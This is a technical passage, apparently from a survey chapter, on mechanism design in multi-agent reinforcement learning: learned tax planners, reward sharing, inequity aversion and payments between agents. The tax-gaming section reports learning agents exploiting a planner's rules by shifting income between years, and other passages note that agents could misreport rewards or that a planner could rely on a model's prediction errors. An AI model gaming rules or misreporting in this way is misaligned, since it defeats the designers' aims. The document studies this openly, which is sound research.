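The planner pursued one of two goals. The first was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is one minus a Gini coefficient, rescaled so that equality is 0 if one agent owns everything. The second was an average of the agents' utilities, weighted towards agents with lower incomes.

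This problem resembles a social dilemma in that agents following their own interests fall short of what the planner wants. But in a social dilemma the group produces less than it could because nobody is made to cooperate, whereas the agents in Gather-Trade-Build produced the most when there were no taxes. They lacked equality, and each increase in equality reduced output. The AI Economist's success is therefore evidence that a planner can learn a good tax, but only indirect evidence that a tax can resolve a social dilemma.

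The agents and the planner learn in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agents learn to maximise their own utility under the current taxes. In the outer loop, the planner learns which taxes raise welfare, given how the agents respond. Both loops use PPO and run at the same time, which makes training unstable. Agents that have not yet learned to earn much can lose so much utility to labour and taxes that they learn to do nothing, and a planner that learns from such agents misjudges the effects of its taxes.

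Zheng and colleagues stabilised training by introducing the difficulties one at a time. The agents first learned without taxes while the penalty for labour gradually rose to its full level. Taxes then began, at rates that were highly random at first. In a preprint with the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report that they capped the rates at 10% and then raised the cap over 27 million steps. The planner started to improve welfare after about 30 million steps, once the researchers had reduced the randomness. If they reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner never improved welfare.

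Training with random taxes also taught the agents to respond to whatever rates they saw. This probably explains why ordinary reinforcement learning worked for this planner but not in Escape Room. When agents react to new rates immediately, the planner's reward in an episode depends on the taxes it chose for that episode.

### The result against a standard formula

The strongest rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For an income z, it sets the marginal rate at

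τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

Here G is the weight the planner gives to people earning more than z, relative to the average person. The parameter a describes how quickly incomes thin out above z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 22% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 8% for an elasticity of 3.

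Those two elasticities come from the four-agent world. A standard regression on incomes and tax rates gave about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare when Zheng and colleagues assumed about 3. They used the higher value in the comparison, which makes it a fairly demanding test.

In a simple economy where a hundred agents each choose once how much to work, the learned taxes closely matched the formula's. In the open version of Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the learned taxes beat the formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

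The formula assumes that one taxpayer's response doesn't affect the others, which is false in a world with trade. Only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. Yet when the rate in that bracket rose, this agent bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less.

The schedule learned in the four-agent world was unusual, with the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. Repeated runs in the same world produced similar schedules, so this pattern is probably not an accident of training. But Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain the schedules intuitively, which would make such a tax hard for a government to defend.

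### Tax gaming

High earners learned to pay less tax by moving work from one year to another, a strategy that Zheng and colleagues call tax gaming. It differs from tax evasion because the agents had no way to hide income.

Gaming can lower an agent's total tax when a higher bracket has a lower rate. Suppose the planner takes 50% of income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% of all other income. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64.4 a year, or 128.8 in total. If it earns all 320 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 80.4. When rates rise with income, bunching income like this raises the total tax, and Zheng and colleagues saw no gaming under a schedule modelled on the progressive US federal income tax. A flat rate, such as the 0.8 in the running game, also prevents gaming, because the total tax depends only on total income.

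The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected more than the other taxes raised. So learning agents can exploit a planner's rules without eliminating its advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the result depends on agents being limited to the simulation's list of actions. Real taxpayers can hide income or move away.

### Language models as taxpayers and planners

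More recent work replaces the trained networks with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model with a synthetic biography based on US census statistics. The worker looks at its pre-tax income and adjusts its labour to suit the person it plays. Another language model, the planner, sets the tax brackets and revises them only after the workers have adapted for a "tax year". The workers and the planner both learn from results in their prompts, without retraining. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the planner and reports more equality without much loss of productivity.

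Like the AI Economist, both studies deal with equality and output, not free-riding. A worker that plays a nurse or a lorry driver may behave more like a person than one that maximises a formula. But its response to a tax is still a language model's prediction of what that person would do, and a planner can learn to rely on errors in that prediction.

### A sharing rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, tested a learned planner on people in a game with a social dilemma. They played in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and the planner decided how to divide it. The planner could not take the coins that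 players had kept, so it could not tax all income, but it could base payouts on what each player had received and contributed.

There were three main alternatives to the learned rule. The table shows what they pay out if one player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone contributes all their coins. The vote shares come from all the coin distributions in the experiment.

| Rule for dividing the fund | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player | Who gains by contributing | Votes for the learned rule against it |
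|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 | Nobody | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 | Everybody | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | Only the poorer players | 54.5% |

Each rival mechanism has a weakness. Equal shares invite free-riding, and in the experiment contributions fell from round to round. Paying players in proportion to the number of coins they contribute removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contribute gives a poor player who contributes 2 coins the same payout as a rich player who contributes 10, so the rich player does better by keeping its 10 coins than by contributing them and receiving 6.4. Poorer players learned to contribute under this mechanism, but rich players' contributions did not increase over time.

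Koster and colleagues trained their planner on simulated players because letting it learn by trial and error on thousands of people would have been too slow and expensive. They first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted. The planner then learned to maximise the votes it received from these simulated players. The researchers tested its rule on new people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process.

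In the final test, each group of human players played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again for money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

The learned rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It was less successful when the starting coins were most unequal. In that case it won only 47.4% of the votes against the rule that pays by fraction contributed, though the difference between the two was not reliable.

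Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that maximised their own returns. When the starting coins were unequal, this planner paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority. The real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share, and 57.2% of all players preferred the rule learned from human behaviour. With equal starting coins, the two rules did about equally well. Any planner that learns in simulation, including one that taxes language models, may do poorly if the real players behave differently from the simulated ones. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the vote how the rule learned from human behaviour would work on independent learners, which may not respond to it as people do.

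In a preprint of the same study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the rule also won 63.3% of the votes against human referees. The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and were paid for each vote. The referees tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

### Common pools on a network

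*Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, points out that a resource that regrows often allows both good and bad equilibria when nobody knows how long the game will last. A planner might then only have to steer the group towards a good equilibrium. But how the planner shares the resource can also determine who is still able to cooperate later.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 individuals on a network. Each is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators put resources into the pools around them, the pools grow, and the planner divides each pool among its members. Individuals also use up resources at every step, and those with too little left cannot cooperate. All individuals copy their neighbours rather than learn from their own rewards, and they are more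 likely to copy neighbours who earned more.

Equal sharing led to almost no cooperation and almost no resources. Sharing in proportion to contributions kept about half of the individuals cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. Under this rule, defectors got nothing, and once their resources fell too low, they could never cooperate again. The learned planner is a neural network that takes the structure of the individuals' network as input. It raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, in 200-step runs on networks where a few individuals have many neighbours.

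People supplied an important part of the planner's solution. All eight training runs failed when the planner learned alone, but seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating three rules written by people: equal sharing, proportional sharing, and a mixture that changed with the state of the pool. Without the mixture, all eight runs failed.

Oin and colleagues also approximated the planner with simpler rules. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the rule distributed about 40% of a pool in equal shares if the group around it was very poor. Otherwise, it distributed more than 86% in proportion to contributions. For other networks, they added the number of neighbours to the rule. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, the rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network, while the neural planner's performance declined on two of them. A rule that people can read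 may therefore also be more reliable, although all of this evidence comes from simulated imitators.

### Who chooses the objective

Zheng and colleagues chose their planner's two objectives, and which of the simpler taxes looked better depended on the objective. The Saez formula always beat the US-style tax on weighted utility, but the US-style tax often won on equality times productivity. The running game shows how a change of objective can reverse a ranking. The sum of payoffs is higher for a lone defection (3) than for mutual defection (2), but equality times productivity, with the AI Economist's measure of equality, is 0 for a lone defection without a tax and 2 for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation scores highest on both objectives, so they conflict only when the planner cannot achieve it.

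A planner may also improve outcomes it isn't rewarded for. Oin and colleagues rewarded theirs only for average resources. Cooperation rose because resources depend on it, but they acknowledge that this objective did not guarantee low inequality.

Democratic AI replaces the researchers' objective with a vote. Someone still has to decide who may vote and which rules are on the ballot, and a majority can use its votes against a minority. The planner trained on simulated payoff-maximisers did something similar to the rich player, and it failed because that player could stop contributing. A minority whose contributions the majority doesn't need would have no such protection. Koster and colleagues suggest building safeguards for minorities into the planner's objective, but someone would have to choose those safeguards too.

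Zheng and colleagues also reject the idea of an "AI government" and see their method as a way to design policies for elected officials to accept or reject. They worry that someone could deliberately use a future version of their system to increase inequality and cite its results as justification. They want others to be able to inspect the code behind any policy based on such simulations.

Voting is harder to justify when the voters are software. A trained agent's vote reflects the rewards its developer chose, and if each agent gets one vote, a developer can gain influence by running more agents.

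## Agents that share rewards or weigh one another's rewards

Agents can redistribute rewards without a central tax if each agrees to transfer part of its reward to the others. Such a reward transfer creates no new reward, but it gives each recipient a reason to help the giver. A developer can also give an agent a similar motive by training it on the others' rewards as well as its own. No reward is transferred in that case, but the agent may give up reward that its owner wanted to keep.

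### How much of its reward an agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out the least that agents have to share. In their simplest arrangement, every agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Cooperating in the running game costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. With the transfer in place, the agent bears only s of the cost and collects 1 − s of the benefit, so cooperating changes its final payoff by

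−s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 3s.

If s is below 2/3, this is positive whatever the partner does, which makes cooperating the dominant choice. In the public goods game, where every agent gets r/n from a contributed unit, contributing changes the contributor's final payoff by

s(r/n − 1) + (1 − s)·r/n = r/n − s,

so each agent has to keep less than r/n.

Agents can also share unevenly, giving more to some than to others. Willis and colleagues look for the arrangement that makes cooperating dominant and lets the agent that keeps the smallest share of its own reward keep as much as possible. That share is the game's general self-interest level. A high level means a mild dilemma, since the agents need only a small stake in one another's rewards. Uneven sharing doesn't help in the running game or the public goods game, so their levels are still 2/3 and r/n. At exactly this level an agent is indifferent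 between cooperating and defecting, so in practice it must keep slightly less.

For two agents, giving away 1/3 of their rewards has the same effect on payoffs as a tax of 2/3 with the revenue shared equally, because each agent ends up with 2/3 of its own reward and 1/3 of its partner's. The tax rate is twice as high because half of the tax comes back to the agent that paid it. With n agents, keeping a share s of one's own reward corresponds to a tax rate of (1 − s)n/(n − 1), and setting s = r/n gives the threshold for the public goods tax. The two schemes differ in who arranges the sharing, since the transfer needs each agent's consent and some way to enforce its promise.

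Transfers can also give away a larger share of an agent's reward than the tax can. Even at a rate of 100%, each of two taxed agents gets back half of its own reward. If the two agents instead swapped their rewards completely, each would gain 2 by cooperating and lose nothing.

### Sharing only with those who can help

Uneven transfers help when an agent's conduct affects some agents more than others. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, three players form a ring. A player that defects gains 1, and a player that cooperates gives 3 to the next player in the ring. If everyone shares equally with both others, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. But each player depends only on the one before it, so it can give that player a quarter of its reward and the third player nothing. A player that cooperates then loses 3/4 of 1 and gains 1/4 of 3. These amounts are equal, so the general self-interest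 level is 3/4.

The advantage of uneven sharing grows with the number of players in the ring. With ten players, equal sharing lets each player keep only 1/4 of its reward, while uneven sharing still lets it keep 3/4. Uneven sharing has no such advantage in the public goods game because each contribution benefits everyone equally.

To find the best transfers in an arbitrary game, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the shares that each agent gives to every other agent and keeps for itself. The program works as follows:

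1. It requires each agent's shares to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1.
2. For every agent and every combination of the others' choices, it requires that defecting pay no more than cooperating after the transfers.
3. It then maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps.

In a three-player game with irregular payoffs, this raised the share that agents could keep from 0.364 with equal sharing to 0.487. But a game with n players has n·2^(n−1) constraints, so computing time rises steeply. On a laptop, a game with 8 players took 0.02 seconds and one with 17 players took 86 seconds.

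The method guarantees a solution only if each additional cooperator raises total welfare, since transfers themselves leave that total unchanged. Willis and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a social dilemma, but Cleanup probably violates it, because if everyone cleans, nobody is left to eat the apples. They examine a similar problem in a three-player game where welfare is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing treats the players alike, so it cannot determine which of them should defect. Uneven transfers can, if the players choose the defector in advance and each keeps only 3/11 of its own reward. The chosen defector then receives about 1.1 and the two cooperators almost 3 each, so the players may well disagree about who has to defect.

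### D3C: learning what to share

A linear program needs the full payoff table, which nobody has for an environment like Cleanup. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents adjust their reward shares while they are still learning how to act. As in the transfers above, each agent controls where its own reward goes, and the total reward stays the same.

The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the smallest total loss the group could achieve. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as perfect coordination. In the running game, suppose an agent's loss is how far its payoff falls short of 3. Mutual defection then has a total loss of 4 and mutual cooperation a total loss of 2, so the price of anarchy is 2. Measuring the shortfall from 4 instead gives losses of 6 and 4 and a ratio of 1.5, though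 the game has not changed. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference payoff is arbitrary.

Calculating the price of anarchy requires finding both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is impractical in a large game. They therefore consider only the short stretch of behaviour that the agents will cover in their next learning step. Over that stretch, the price of anarchy is at most the largest of the agents' individual values

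ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² / (μ fᵢ)).

Here fᵢ is agent i's loss after sharing, Δt is the length of the step and μ is a constant the designer chooses. The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the agent's loss grows while all the agents learn. The second is large when the agent could still reduce its loss a lot by changing its own behaviour. The bound holds when the steps are small and the losses are positive and change smoothly. For their experiments, Gemp and colleagues simplified the expression in brackets to dfᵢ/dt + ε, where ε is a fixed margin. This version also works for negative losses.

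A rising loss is a sign of a social dilemma because each agent is trying to lower its own loss. If both agents in the running game are equally cooperative and each reduces its probability of cooperating by 0.01, each gains 0.01 from its own change and loses 0.02 from its partner's, so both end up worse off. If each keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, the slope of its reward after sharing, with respect to its own probability of cooperating, is 2 − 3s. Their payoffs therefore stop falling once s drops to 2/3, the self-interest level that Willis and colleagues derived. With no margin, the rule would stop increasing sharing between these two agents at that level. It would also not increase sharing between two agents that had already settled on defection, since their losses would no longer be rising. A positive margin makes the rule respond to a constant loss too.

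In worlds where the agents cannot calculate these rates, each agent estimates them by trial:

1. It starts with a weight of 0.99 on keeping its own reward and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the others.
2. It changes its weights slightly at random and holds them there for a random number of training steps.
3. During this trial, every agent broadcasts its reward at each step and learns from its own mixture of everyone's rewards.
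4. At the end, the agent compares its average return with that of the previous trial. If the return fell, or did not rise by enough to exceed the margin, it moves its weights in the opposite direction to the random change. Otherwise it leaves them alone.
5. It then starts a new trial.

### What D3C achieved, and what agents had to reveal

Gemp and colleagues first tested D3C with exact gradients. In a traffic network with four drivers, the average journey took 65 minutes before a shortcut opened. Selfish drivers all took it, which lengthened the average journey to 80 minutes. Drivers using D3C stayed close to the best achievable time. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses separately how to treat every other player, the price of anarchy for selfish learners was 10/9, so there was little room for improvement. D3C lowered it to 1, and also reached 1 in a harsher version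 where it started at 10.

They then turned to three simulated worlds in which the agents used the trial method.

| World | The dilemma | Result with D3C |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Your-Brother | A predator chases two agents round a table, and one can escape only if the other moves out of its way | Returns approached the maximum |
| Coins | Any coin earns an agent 1, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs the other agent 2 | Returns approached those of agents trained on the total reward, though some runs swung between cooperation and defection |
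| Cleanup, five agents | Someone has to leave the apples to clean the river | Total and individual returns rose above those of selfish learners |

In Cleanup, D3C also divided the work more evenly than training on the total reward did. Agents trained on the total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned and earned nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned some reward.

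Willis and colleagues object that D3C can miss the best outcome because it trades off the group's loss against a penalty for sharing. That may be true in Coins, but Gemp and colleagues set the penalty to zero everywhere else. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that agents may still fail to coordinate even when the price of anarchy is 1, because that value does not determine which of several good equilibria they should play.

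The trial method needs less information than most of the planners. Agents reveal their rewards to everyone at every step, but not their policies or learning rules. The exact version needs much more, since each agent must compute with all the others' loss functions. The experiments did not test whether agents would report their rewards honestly. An agent that understates its reward gives the others less to learn from, and if the shares are real payments, it also keeps more for itself.

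### Envy and guilt

The mixing in D3C adapts to the game. Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a fixed dislike of inequality, following a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, it learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight α penalises the agent for earning less than others, which resembles envy, and β penalises it for earning more, which resembles guilt.

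In the running game, a lone defector gets 3 more than its partner, so guilt reduces its reward to 3 − 3β. Defecting against a cooperator is therefore worse than cooperating when β is above 1/3. But an agent that faces a defector gets 1 by defecting and −3α by cooperating, so neither envy nor guilt makes it cooperate. Guilt alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, cooperating gives a higher expected reward only if the partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. A sufficiently large reward transfer makes cooperating better whatever the partner does.

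In Harvest and Cleanup, agents seldom earn their rewards at the same moment, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ and λ set how fast past rewards fade. Every agent could see every other agent's total. The strongest results came with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning soon relieves an agent's guilt because it produces apples for others to eat. Envy did not help, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

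In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, but envy improved them greatly, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined those that picked more than it did, which taught them to pick less, though the fines used up much of the gain. In both worlds, the benefit of envy or guilt disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal. They conclude that these preferences help partly by immediately penalising conduct whose harm comes much later.

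### Agents with unequal abilities

Comparing raw rewards makes sense only if agents that behave the same way get the same rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. Their payoffs are those of the running game, minus 8 for the prisoner with the earlier conviction and minus 3 for the other.

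The dilemma itself has not changed, but the preferences no longer support mutual cooperation. The disadvantaged prisoner is 5 behind when both cooperate and only 2 behind when it alone defects, so envy raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. The advantaged prisoner is ahead in every outcome, and if its β is above 1/3, it does better by cooperating even when the other defects. Aversion to inequality in raw rewards thus encourages the disadvantaged prisoner to exploit the advantaged one.

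Demir and colleagues make three corrections. The main one is to measure each agent's running total against its own range,

(eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far. In the example, both prisoners then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and the five extra years no longer count. The agents use this score only for the comparison and still earn their original rewards. The second correction multiplies α and β by a weight for each agent, so that agents with more influence on the world have stronger preferences. The third lets an agent see only the scores of agents nearby, which also pass on their latest estimates for agents out of sight.

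The corrections were tested in Coins with one agent that earned 1.5 per coin and another that earned 0.5. Selfish learners took coins of both colours and averaged a return of about zero. The uncorrected preferences brought some cooperation, but with the corrected ones both agents learned faster and took only coins of their own colour. In Harvest, with five high earners and five low earners, the uncorrected penalties for falling behind were so heavy that the low earners stopped moving. The corrections made both groups active again and reduced the shooting. They also improved results when the agents differed in what their actions could do, for example when half of them had a wider beam.

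One remaining weakness is that Demir and colleagues set the agents' weights by hand, so somebody has to decide which agents are advantaged and by how much. Another is that the range is based on the rewards an agent has earned rather than those it could have earned. An agent that others have always kept from the apples can therefore score the maximum of 1 on a very poor day, if that day is its best so far. The correction treats agents as equal when they do equally well relative to their own past rewards, which is a defensible idea of fairness but not the only one.

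### Whether an owner would agree

Gemp and colleagues found that agents earned more individually when all of them used D3C than when none did. Those experiments did not measure what an agent could earn by staying out while the others shared rewards, which an owner would want to know before deciding whether to join.

Suppose each agent in the running game decides separately whether to give away slightly more than a third of its reward. If only one does, neither has a large enough stake in the other's reward to cooperate, so both defect. The table shows the reward an agent ends up with, with the transfer rounded to a third.

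| | Partner shares | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2 | 0.67 |
| Agent refuses | 1.33 | 1 |

Sharing is the better choice only if the partner shares too, so the decision is a Stag Hunt. An agreement that takes effect only when both sign removes the risk of sharing alone, because an agent that signs alone still gets 1.

An agent can also gain by sharing alone, if it shares enough. When it gives away slightly more than half of its reward, its selfish partner does better by cooperating. The giver defects, earns 3 and keeps about 1.5, compared with 1 under mutual defection. The partner can then return slightly more than a quarter of its own reward, which makes the giver cooperate too. The agent that shared first ends up with about 1.5 and its partner with about 2.5, so each would rather wait for the other to share first.

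The problem is worse in larger groups. In a public goods game with six agents and r = 3, agents contribute only if each keeps less than half of its own reward. If all six share, all contribute and each ends up with 3. If one stays out and the other five share only among themselves, those five still contribute and get 2.5 each, while the outsider gets 3.5. The outsider therefore gains 1 − r/n by staying out, the same as it would gain by free-riding in the original game. If the agreement took effect only when all six signed, joining would be worthwhile, but any one agent could block it or demand something in return for signing.

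Gemp and colleagues prove that D3C agents can outperform selfish ones in the same group. In their ten-player prisoner's dilemma with five selfish players, a D3C agent has a loss of 8.2 and a selfish one a loss of more than 9. But the cooperators in that game can cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Their cooperation also hurts the outsiders, because each player prefers the others to fight. In a public goods game or in Harvest, outsiders benefit from everyone else's restraint, so the proof gives little reason to expect the same result there. Agents that adjusted their shares to lower only their own original loss, as a selfish owner might want, solved the two-player prisoner's dilemma but failed with three, five and ten players.

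Agents with unequal stakes may also disagree about the terms of an agreement. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives one agent 3 and the other 1, and mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. To remove the dilemma, each agent must keep no more than half of its reward. If each keeps half and gives the rest to the other, both end up with 6. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the first agent might reasonably demand more. It cannot keep more of its own reward, because it would then defect. Willis and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could hold the surplus and give it only to agents that cooperated, which would allow a split of 8 and 4. Expectations can also prevent an agreement. In Chicken, an agent that is confident its opponent will cooperate expects a higher reward from defecting than from signing.

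A built-in preference requires no signed agreement, but the owner still collects only the original reward. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt resolved Cleanup only when the whole group had it. In Harvest, one envious agent is enough, but it loses reward with every fine it imposes, while the whole group enjoys the extra apples. Each owner would therefore prefer someone else's agent to impose the fines. The weights that Demir and colleagues add place the greatest demands on the most influential agents, whose owners may have the least reason to accept them. An owner could also remove the preference after the other agents had learned to clean, and those agents would have to infer the change from its agent's behaviour.

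## Agents that pay one another to cooperate

An agent can also pay its partner for each cooperative act as it happens, instead of giving away a fixed share of everything it earns. In the running game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the partner pays between 1 and 2 for this, both end up better off.

Suppose each agent can offer to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. If only one makes the offer, the other cooperates, while the payer keeps defecting because nobody pays it to cooperate. The payer gets 3 from the game and pays out 1.5. If both make the offer, both cooperate and the payments cancel. The table shows an agent's payoff after payments.

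| | Partner pays | Partner doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent doesn't pay | 1.5 | 1 |

Paying leaves an agent 0.5 better off whatever its partner does. Under reward sharing, by contrast, an agent that gave away a third of its reward lost out if its partner gave nothing. On this calculation, selfish agents should start paying one another without any agreement, but in practice they often don't. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only once the recipient has learned from it, and agents that can make more elaborate promises may use them to avoid cooperating.

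### Gifts from ordinary learners

The simplest design, called gifting, adds a "give reward" action to an agent's existing actions and trains the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. An unconditional gift doesn't change the recipient's incentives, so the giver has to make gifts depend on the recipient's cooperation.

Suppose an agent gives 2 with probability z whenever its partner cooperates, and the partner cooperates with probability q. The giver gives away an average of 2zq a round, so the slope of its payoff in z is −2q. The slope of the partner's payoff in q is 2z − 1. If z and q both start at 0.5, the partner has no reason to change, but the giver does better by giving less. After one step of size 0.01, z is 0.49 and the partner's slope is negative. The gifts eventually stop, and the partner goes back to defecting.

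Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that gifting fails because an ordinary learner adds up its rewards within one episode, while a gift usually takes several episodes to change the recipient's behaviour. They cite earlier experiments by Lupu and Precup in which gifting could improve cooperation, but only during certain phases of training. Gifts might do better in a Stag Hunt, where cooperation can continue after the incentives stop.

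### A payment function that looks ahead

Yang and colleagues' own design, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second function alongside its policy. The function takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just chosen to do, and returns a payment to each of them, between zero and a cap. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
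2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment function according to how well it did in the new episode.

In step 2, recipient j changes its policy parameters θⱼ to

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + ηⱼ Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ.

Here πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that agent j takes action aₜ given its observation oₜ, and ηⱼ is its step size. Gₜ is the discounted sum of its rewards from step t onwards, including payments. The update makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it.

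In step 4, payer i changes the parameters φᵢ of its payment function by

Δφᵢ = κ [ Σⱼ (∇_φᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ − α ∇_φᵢ Lᵢ ],

where κ is a step size and the sum runs over the other agents. Jᵢ is the payer's expected reward from the game in the new episode, without payments received. Lᵢ is the discounted total of what it paid in the first episode, and α is the weight on that cost. The factor ∇_φᵢ θ̂ⱼ measures how a change in the payments would have altered what the recipient learned, and ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ measures what that alteration is worth to the payer. This is the planner's meta-gradient with the payer's own reward in place of welfare.

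In the running game, if the payer offers b for cooperation, its partner's probability of cooperating rises by η(b − 1) in one learning step. Each unit of that probability is worth 2 to the payer. If the payer's objective leaves out the cost of the payment, its gradient with respect to b is therefore 2η, and the offer grows until it exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. Their game is the running game with 3 subtracted from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

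The proof leaves out the cost of the payments. With the cost included, the slope becomes 2η − αq. If η is 0.01 and the payer counts its payments in full (α = 1), the slope is negative when the partner cooperates more than 2% of the time. The payer counts the whole cost but only the benefit from one learning step, although the change in behaviour may last much longer. Yang and colleagues found α hard to set. When it was too high, payments fell to zero before they could have any effect. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, and the researchers set α to zero in the prisoner's dilemma.

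### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues ran every method 20 times in Escape Room, the door-and-lever game, with two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, and with three agents, two of whom must pull it. The best possible total rewards are 9 and 8, respectively.

| Agents | Result |
|---|---|
| LIO | Close to the best total in both versions |
| LIO with estimated models of the other agents | Solved both versions, but learned more slowly |
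| Ordinary learners | Negative totals, because they stayed put or rushed to the closed door |
| Ordinary learners with gifting | Sometimes succeeded, with large differences between runs |
| LOLA with gifting | Sometimes succeeded, with large differences between runs |

LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) also anticipates what other agents will learn, but tries to influence their learning through its ordinary actions, which here included giving fixed rewards.

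An asymmetric version, in which one agent can only use the door and the other can only pull the lever, tests the delay more cleanly. Ordinary learners with gifting failed, and LOLA found the solution in two of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also tried a gifting agent that kept its behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and then learned from its average reward at the end. This agent improved, but much more slowly than LIO. A gifting agent can therefore do without a model of the recipient's learning if it waits long enough to see the effect of a gift, at least when only one agent pays and the recipient learns quickly.

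The Cleanup experiments used two agents on small, fully visible maps. LIO agents collected more apples than ordinary learners, gifting agents and agents with a built-in guilt penalty, and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked apples and paid the cleaner. The ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

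Those scores leave out the payments. Chelărescu (2021) included them in a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With LIO's default settings, one agent ended up with about +100 and the other, which made most of the payments, with about −60. Independent learners got about +5 each, so the pair did better in total but the payer did worse. Whenever the payer tried to pay less, its partner stopped cooperating.

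The cost weight probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.0001 in Cleanup, so a payment worth two apples counted as a cost of only 0.0002. This gave agents little reason to look for the smallest payment that works. LIO's Cleanup result is therefore good evidence that payments can organise a division of labour, but weak evidence that a self-interested agent would make them.

### Promises that undo one another

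The payment range at the start of this section assumes that an agent can only decide whether to pay for its partner's cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let both players promise each other any payment for each combination of actions. The players announce their promises simultaneously before the game. The promises are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows all the payoffs. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, would expect an efficient outcome under these conditions.

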